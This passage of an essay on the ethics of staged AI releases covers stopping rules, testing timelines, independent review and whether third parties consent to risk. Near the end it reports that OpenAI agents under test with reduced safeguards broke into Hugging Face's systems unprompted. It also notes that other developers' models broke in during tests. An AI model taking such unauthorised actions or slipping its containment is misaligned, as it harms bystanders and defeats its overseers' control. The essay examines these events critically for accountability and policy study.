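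The calculation also does not distinguish a developer that ignores misuse from one that never sees any. The 400 people who first used DALL·E 2 were unlikely to include a serious offender, and OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies of GPT-2. Even a conscientious developer would have opened the next stage in both cases. Some of the twelve passes are therefore evidence against the second premise, that a limited stage can reveal misuse, and do not test whether the developer was willing to stop.

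### Published stopping rules

A record of completed releases is weak evidence, so outsiders need to look at how the developer decides whether to proceed. A developer that is learning from each stage should be able to say in advance what would make it stop.

For example, a developer could promise not to admit the next 100,000 users if reviewers confirm more than 20 fraud attempts among the first 10,000. It should also promise not to admit them if its monitoring catches fewer than half of the imitation frauds its testers carry out. Without the second condition, a developer could go ahead with the expansion because it hadn't looked for fraud.

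Many developers have published rules of a different kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a shared commitment to halt development if a model gains capabilities of concern before the developer has suitable protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a "Critical" capability triggers the same requirement during development. These rules do require developers to stop, and for biological weapons a rule based on capability is better than one that waits for misuse. But because they depend on what a model can do, they would not be triggered if the early users of a less capable model turned out to include far more fraudsters than expected.

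The word "sufficiently" also leaves a lot to judgement, and so do the stage reviews in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally offers it to people outside the company. The model needs to pass a safety review to move to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the protections together are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it will have.

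This improves on a bare schedule because OpenAI has committed to a decision at each step and says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But reasonable reviewers could disagree about what evidence is sufficient, and outsiders can't check such a judgement as they could check a number. The first two stages also can't reveal how the public would misuse a model, because the only users are OpenAI's own staff. That evidence has to come from steps within the third stage.

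A company can usually rewrite a rule it has published, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, but people can at least see the change.

### Stage lengths that depend on evidence

A developer that uses a release stage to answer a question should keep the stage open until it has the answer. If it needs 300,000 independent users to have a good chance of seeing a rare kind of misuse, the stage should last until that many people have used the system for long enough to misuse it. A stage that ends on the day of a product launch was probably not designed to answer a question.

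OpenAI has a good recent record on this point. It says its new requirements slow down releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time. It also delayed GPT-6 Astra.

The time developers give outside testers before a release is less encouraging. miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had seven days to test OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and three weeks to test GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. For comparison, the European code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk.

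The list may contain errors, because its compiler used an AI model for the research and only spot-checked the results. It also covers tests rather than stages of release, and many developers don't publish how long their tests lasted. Still, when a tester says there wasn't time for a proper assessment and the developer releases the model anyway, the launch date evidently determined the length of the test.

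Governments can set arbitrary lengths too. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that OpenAI's customer-by-customer release of GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks, and that officials had published no criteria or timeline for it. A June 2026 executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to work out how developers should give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the resulting framework secret. De Mooy considers such reviews reasonable in principle but wants published thresholds and fixed time limits. She notes that export controls have long combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment.

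### Deciders who are independent of sales

The person who decides whether to open the next stage should not lose money or standing by saying no. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company makes recommendations about safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* likewise reported in 2025 that management had the final say.

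Under the stage reviews of November 2026, the advisory group "may" review a decision, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The committee is further removed from sales than the executives are, but if its involvement is optional, the people responsible for revenue could still decide an ordinary case alone.

OpenAI has also invited outsiders to assess its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first "embedded assessors", who get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. They will mostly study how the models behave and whether OpenAI would notice if that behaviour went wrong, and they will publish reports. The reports are useful because they could embarrass OpenAI over a bad decision, but the assessors don't make the decision themselves.

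Some researchers doubt that the assessors will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to staff matters a great deal for judging whether a release was justified, because test results can show that a model was risky, but assessors would usually need to talk to colleagues or read messages to learn whether someone had already promised the launch to a customer.

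### The warnings OpenAI's employees gave

The most direct evidence for the charge comes from inside OpenAI. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reprints a New York Times investigation from September 2026. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

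The reporters saw the messages, so the account does not rest only on memory. But the employees remain anonymous, and the public has not seen the full emails. The article also discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that the company was committed to safety, took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". None of this contradicts the reported answer about release dates. Pusateri also said that OpenAI acted immediately on flaws reported by outside researchers. One such researcher, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, disputes this, saying that his team's report languished until he contacted people he knew at the company.

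The warnings were about security during tests, and the harm that followed came from the models' own actions, so this is not a case of executives seeing misuse in one stage and opening the next anyway. But a company that cuts back on monitoring to meet a deadline will also miss misuse, and it can then truthfully say it found no reason to stop. Checks between stages probably fail this way more often than because someone ignores clear evidence.

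The report is hard to reconcile with the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra unless OpenAI's priorities changed in between. They may well have, since the Hugging Face attack came after the emails but before the cancellation and the new reviews. If so, OpenAI learned to stop from a public disaster, when a supporter of iterative deployment would have wanted it to learn from the warnings. The state of California takes a harsher view, alleging in a lawsuit filed in November that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development above safety. A court has yet to test the claim.

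### Fixed waiting periods

A law could set a minimum period for safety testing so that a launch date doesn't cut it short. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using it internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems only show up in long tasks or among many agents working together. It would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a specified version early.

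The proposal is mainly about models that misbehave inside a company, but a legislature could apply the same wait to public releases. An executive could no longer shorten the tests to meet a release date, so employees like those at OpenAI would at least have the time they were asking for. But the length of the wait would not depend on evidence, so ten days might be too long for a small update and far too short for a model that can run for weeks.

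AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* objects to delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and its own internal use. Otherwise the developer can keep using a powerful model that nobody outside can examine. The waiting period in annawang's proposal partly meets this objection because it covers internal use, but it allows training to continue.

A rule that sets a waiting period also doesn't specify what the developer should do with the results. A company could find something worrying during 90 days of testing and still release the model on the 91st day, so the rule would work much better with a published condition for stopping the release.

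## Consent and the public as a test population

A developer could set a sensible rule for stopping a release, follow it, and still be running tests on people who never agreed to take part. The last premise of the argument for iterative deployment is that exposing people to the risk is permissible. The objection to that premise has five steps:

1. A release meant to produce knowledge about harm is an experiment.
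2. The people exposed to the release bear its risks.
3. Nobody asked them.
4. Experiments on people need those people's consent.
5. So the release is wrong.

### Whether a release is an experiment

Sociologists were describing new technologies as experiments on society long before the release of chatbots. Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, start from scientists' freedom to make mistakes, which depends on laboratory errors being reversible or having negligible effects outside. When a company or government tests a technology by putting it to use, society takes on the risk of error.

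One of Krohn and Weyer's examples is dioxin, a poisonous by-product of some weedkillers. A German manufacturer wrote to warn the rest of the industry in 1957, but the American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Scientists then learned more from sick workers, customers, and the spraying of herbicides in the Vietnam War. Plaintiffs later accused Dow of doing no research on long-term exposure. Krohn and Weyer reply that "the exposure was the research process".

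On this view, a social change counts as an experiment only if somebody forms hypotheses about what will happen, sets up a situation to test them, and observes the effects as part of organised research. The release of GPT-3 fits this definition quite well, since OpenAI predicted certain kinds of misuse, monitored its customers for them, and published what it learned. A company that released a similar model and never looked for misuse would not be experimenting in this sense. It would also be behaving worse, so a developer can't answer the objection by monitoring less.

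The Common Rule, the main US policy on research with human subjects, defines research more narrowly, as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A developer that studies fraud only to improve its own filters could say that it isn't seeking general knowledge. Marshall University compares this definition with the Food and Drug Administration's, which has no such requirement and covers any experiment that involves a test article, such as a new drug, and a human subject. But the Common Rule applies to research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so an AI company that pays for its own release will normally fall outside it. The company's legal obligations don't determine whether it should ask people for consent.

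*Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) objects that in an ordinary experiment the experimenter controls the system from outside, which nobody can do when the system is part of society. This seems right about a dam or a national power grid, but a hosted AI model is closer to a laboratory, because the developer chooses the users, switches features on and off, records what people do, and can shut the model down. A textbook chapter, *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, adds that being experimental is a matter of degree. A minor update to a chatbot is hardly an experiment, but releasing the first model that can phone strangers clearly is.

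A fraudster who misuses a model is more to blame for the harm than its developer. But a developer that begins a release stage to learn about misuse expects some misuse to happen, and would learn less if none did. It is also mostly risking other people's savings and reputations.

### Facebook's study of emotions

The best-known precedent is an experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 of its users from 11 to 18 January 2012. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. Facebook's software hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on any one viewing, depending on the user. For two control groups, the software hid a similar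 share of posts at random.

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The average participant who posted wrote about 200 words that week, so the drop in positive words amounts to about one word for every five people.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time, but Cornell's ethics board decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After the paper drew criticism, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow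 the Common Rule, and he defended the decision to publish. He still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

People objected to Facebook's experiment even though its effects were tiny, so the complaint can't have been only about harm. Facebook had changed what people saw in order to study their moods, and hadn't told them. The researchers could also have selected anyone who viewed Facebook in English, including someone who was already depressed, and a small average effect is little evidence of how the experiment would affect that person.

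An AI developer could easily repeat this division of labour by releasing a model as an ordinary product and later giving university researchers the records, so that no ethics board reviewed the release. The comparison is unfair to AI developers because they give users a useful tool, whereas Facebook's participants got nothing new. But it is also too kind to them, because everyone in Facebook's experiment had at least opened an account, while AI misuse can harm people who have never used the model.

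### Testers, users and third parties

Selected testers come closest to giving real consent, because they know they are taking part in a test and can normally refuse or leave. Their agreement still has limits, as artists testing Sora showed when they protested against their terms. Employees' consent is more doubtful, because they may not feel free to say no when a manager asks them to try a new model. OpenAI reserved half of the first 400 places in the DALL·E 2 preview for its own staff.

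Ordinary users accept terms of service, usually without reading them, because they want the product. This is reasonable evidence that they accept familiar risks, such as a wrong answer, but poor evidence that they agreed to an experiment, for the reason Verma gave. Developers could get better evidence of consent fairly cheaply by telling users when a model is new and what the company is monitoring, and by letting them stay on the old model.

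Third parties do not consent to the deployment. They include women whose photographs people altered with Grok, parents who get a call from a cloned voice, and companies whose servers attackers break into. Many will never use the system, and some will never learn that anyone used it on them.

Users can't consent on behalf of non-users, because people can waive only their own claims. A patient can't accept the risks of an operation for the man in the next bed. Misuse makes the problem worse, because the user who accepted the terms may be the one committing fraud. His acceptance gives the developer grounds to ban him but doesn't help his victim. The victim also can't withdraw, as a tester or user can, because she never joined.

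Some people are both users and third parties. A woman who posts a photo on X has accepted the platform's terms, but if a stranger uses Grok to edit it so that she appears undressed, she is harmed as a third party, because having an account gave her no say over the request.

The Common Rule has the same gap. It defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A fraud victim whom the developer never hears of is not a subject. She might become one if the developer studied chat records containing private details about her, but the rule would then address the use of her data, not the loss of her money. HHS has at least taken up the general topic. Its *Revised Common Rule Resources* lists a 2021 workshop on third-party research risks.

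### How much consent to require

A developer that gives what it will learn about misuse as a reason to release an AI system takes on some of an experimenter's duties. Supporters of iterative deployment can object that the makers of all new products learn from their use, and nobody calls a new toaster an experiment on the public. But the toaster's maker doesn't give that learning as a reason to sell it. An experimenter's duties include designing a study that can answer its question. Medical ethicists regard bad science as unethical because it exposes people to risk without producing knowledge. By that standard, a deployment stage that is too small or too poorly monitored to reveal misuse is unethical.

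They can also reply that an unstaged release would expose more people. Suppose releasing a system to everyone at once would lead to 1,000 fraud victims in a population of 100 million. If a first stage causes 1% of that harm and has an 80% chance of revealing the problem in time to prevent the rest, staging cuts the expected number of victims to about 208. Each person's risk falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 480,000. Anyone who didn't know whether she would be a victim should prefer the staged release.

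Like the earlier worked example, this calculation doesn't show that the developer should release the system at all. A person who gains nothing from the system would prefer that nobody released it. The calculation also treats the risk as evenly spread. If a developer releases the system in one country first, people there bear more of the early risk, and people elsewhere get a safer product.

The strongest reply is that requiring everyone's consent would forbid most technology, including cars, which pedestrians never agreed to. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, gives three reasons why individual consent fails for new technologies. Developers often cannot identify everyone the technology might affect. If they could, each person would have a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. And when some risks are unknown, nobody can give people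 the information they need to make an informed decision.

He also considers a proposal by the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger, in which a group of people with similar interests and exposure consents on behalf of the rest. If the group has to be unanimous, each member again has a veto. He doubts that a majority decision would still count as informed consent.

The fourth step of the objection is therefore too strong as a general rule, but for some AI features developers can ask the third party for consent. Someone who uploads a voice or a face has usually chosen a particular person, and the developer can require a recording in which that person agrees, as OpenAI now does for custom voices. Developers can be excused from asking future victims of phishing because nobody can identify those people in advance, but that excuse doesn't cover a developer that lets users copy a named person's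 voice after ticking a box.

### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel instead asked what else would make an experiment with a technology acceptable. He went through three codes for research on people (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule) and sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics. He then adapted them to technologies whose risks are partly unknown and may fall on whole communities.

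| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | (1) No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits; (2) monitoring that respects privacy; (3) ability and willingness to adapt or stop; (4) containment of risks as far as reasonably possible; (5) deliberate, gradual scaling up; (6) flexibility, without locking society in; (7) no undermining of society's resilience |
| Doing good | (8) Reasonable expectation of social benefits; (9) clear responsibilities for running and stopping the experiment |
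| Respect for autonomy | (10) Subjects are informed; (11) democratically legitimate bodies approve; (12) subjects can influence the experiment; (13) subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | (14) Vulnerable people are excluded, get extra protection or particularly benefit; (15) fair distribution of hazards and benefits; (16) harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated |

Iterative deployment meets the second, third and fifth conditions almost by definition, at least when a developer does it properly. Hosted models also do well on the ninth, because one company runs the release and can end it. The first condition takes a factual premise, that some misuse can be discovered only through release, and makes it a moral requirement. A tester could have found Microsoft Designer's loophole before release, for example, so exposing the public to it was unnecessary.

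Staged releases do much worse on conditions 11 to 16, especially for third parties. No elected body approved most of the releases of the past seven years. People who appear in deepfakes cannot influence the release or withdraw from it, and few get compensation.

Van de Poel presents the conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. He doesn't rank them, so his framework doesn't determine how far careful monitoring makes up for the lack of public approval. That probably depends on the harm. Gradual scaling and good filters may be enough when the worst likely result is more spam, but not when a stranger may end up in a sexual image that will circulate permanently, because she bears nearly all the harm and gets none of the benefit.

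### The Hugging Face incident

If the public hasn't agreed to be part of a test, a developer could test the system only inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was doing this with an unreleased research model when agents under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation with reduced safeguards and took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident was therefore not misuse. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

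Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company traced the intrusion to its agents the next day and disclosed this on 21 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no evidence of tampering with its public models. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models during tests.

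In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the incident to a new aeroplane crashing onto people who weren't passengers during a test flight. Like those people, Hugging Face had not agreed to the test. In Krohn and Weyer's terms, OpenAI was relying on the freedom of the laboratory after containment had failed.

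The incident weakens the assumption that withholding a system protects everyone outside the developer. Internal tests may be riskier for bystanders in one respect, because developers often switch off safeguards that a public version would have. Dangerous internal tests should therefore meet the same ethical standards as public stages of deployment. Withholding the system still keeps fraudsters from using it, so the incident doesn't justify releasing it.

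OpenAI's description of the incident also drew criticism. The National reports that Sam Altman thanked Hugging Face "for the partnership on this", and that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru mocked the word "partnership", since Hugging Face had found an intruder and then discovered who it was. Hugging Face did choose to work with OpenAI on the investigation, but that doesn't mean it had agreed to the risk.

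### Substitutes for individual consent

A public authority can accept a risk on behalf of people who can't be asked individually, as legislatures do for cars and regulators do for medicines. Van de Poel worries that a majority may accept harms that fall on a minority, so he adds conditions about fairness and influence. Voters might approve an image tool whose victims are mostly women and girls. A government also can't accept risks for people in other countries, so American approval doesn't cover people in Indonesia, whose government made its own decision to block Grok. And if officials keep their criteria secret, as the White House plans to do with its framework for early access, people can't tell what risk the government has accepted for them.

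Independent ethics review could begin without waiting for a new regulator. It would have to cover a release no matter who ran it, to keep the release from escaping review as Facebook's study did, and reviewers would have to count third parties as people at risk. They could use the Common Rule's standard of minimal risk, meaning a risk no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in daily life. One more scam email might meet that standard, but a convincing sexual deepfake would not. The standard could loosen, however, as AI fraud becomes a more common part of daily life, and a board might then approve risks it would have refused a few years earlier.

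Compensation would give developers a reason to be careful, but victims have to know whom to claim from. Suppose a release stage earns a developer $4 million and causes $10 million of fraud. The developer would lose money if it had to compensate every victim in full. But if victims could trace only a quarter of the losses to its model, it would pay $2.5 million and still make $1.5 million. A fund that every developer paid into could compensate people who can't identify the model, though it would give each company less reason to improve its own safeguards.

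The Hugging Face case suggests that the present arrangements favour victims with bargaining power. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and to publish the details. A pensioner who has lost her savings can't arrange such a meeting. The law may not help much either. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins points out that the crime is knowingly hacking a website, which is hard to apply when a company's software does it unprompted. Compensation is also a weak substitute for permission where the harm is permanent, because no payment can restore someone's privacy.

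Notice is the easiest substitute for consent. It lets people protect themselves even if they can't refuse. OpenAI, for example, warned banks to stop relying on customers' voices to verify their identity. Notice of incidents matters too, but the law requires little of it. Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator quoted in Transformer, believes that the Hugging Face break-in would not have counted as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but they can file these reports privately.

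If a developer announces a stage in advance, offenders can avoid detection by waiting until it ends. A quiet trial on a random 1% of users makes this harder, but it is also the design most like Facebook's experiment. A developer could reduce the conflict by saying in advance that it runs unannounced trials, letting users opt out of all of them and, after each trial, publishing its dates, the number of people involved and the misuse it found. Offenders wouldn't know which weeks to avoid, and someone defrauded during a trial would at least know which company to ask about it.
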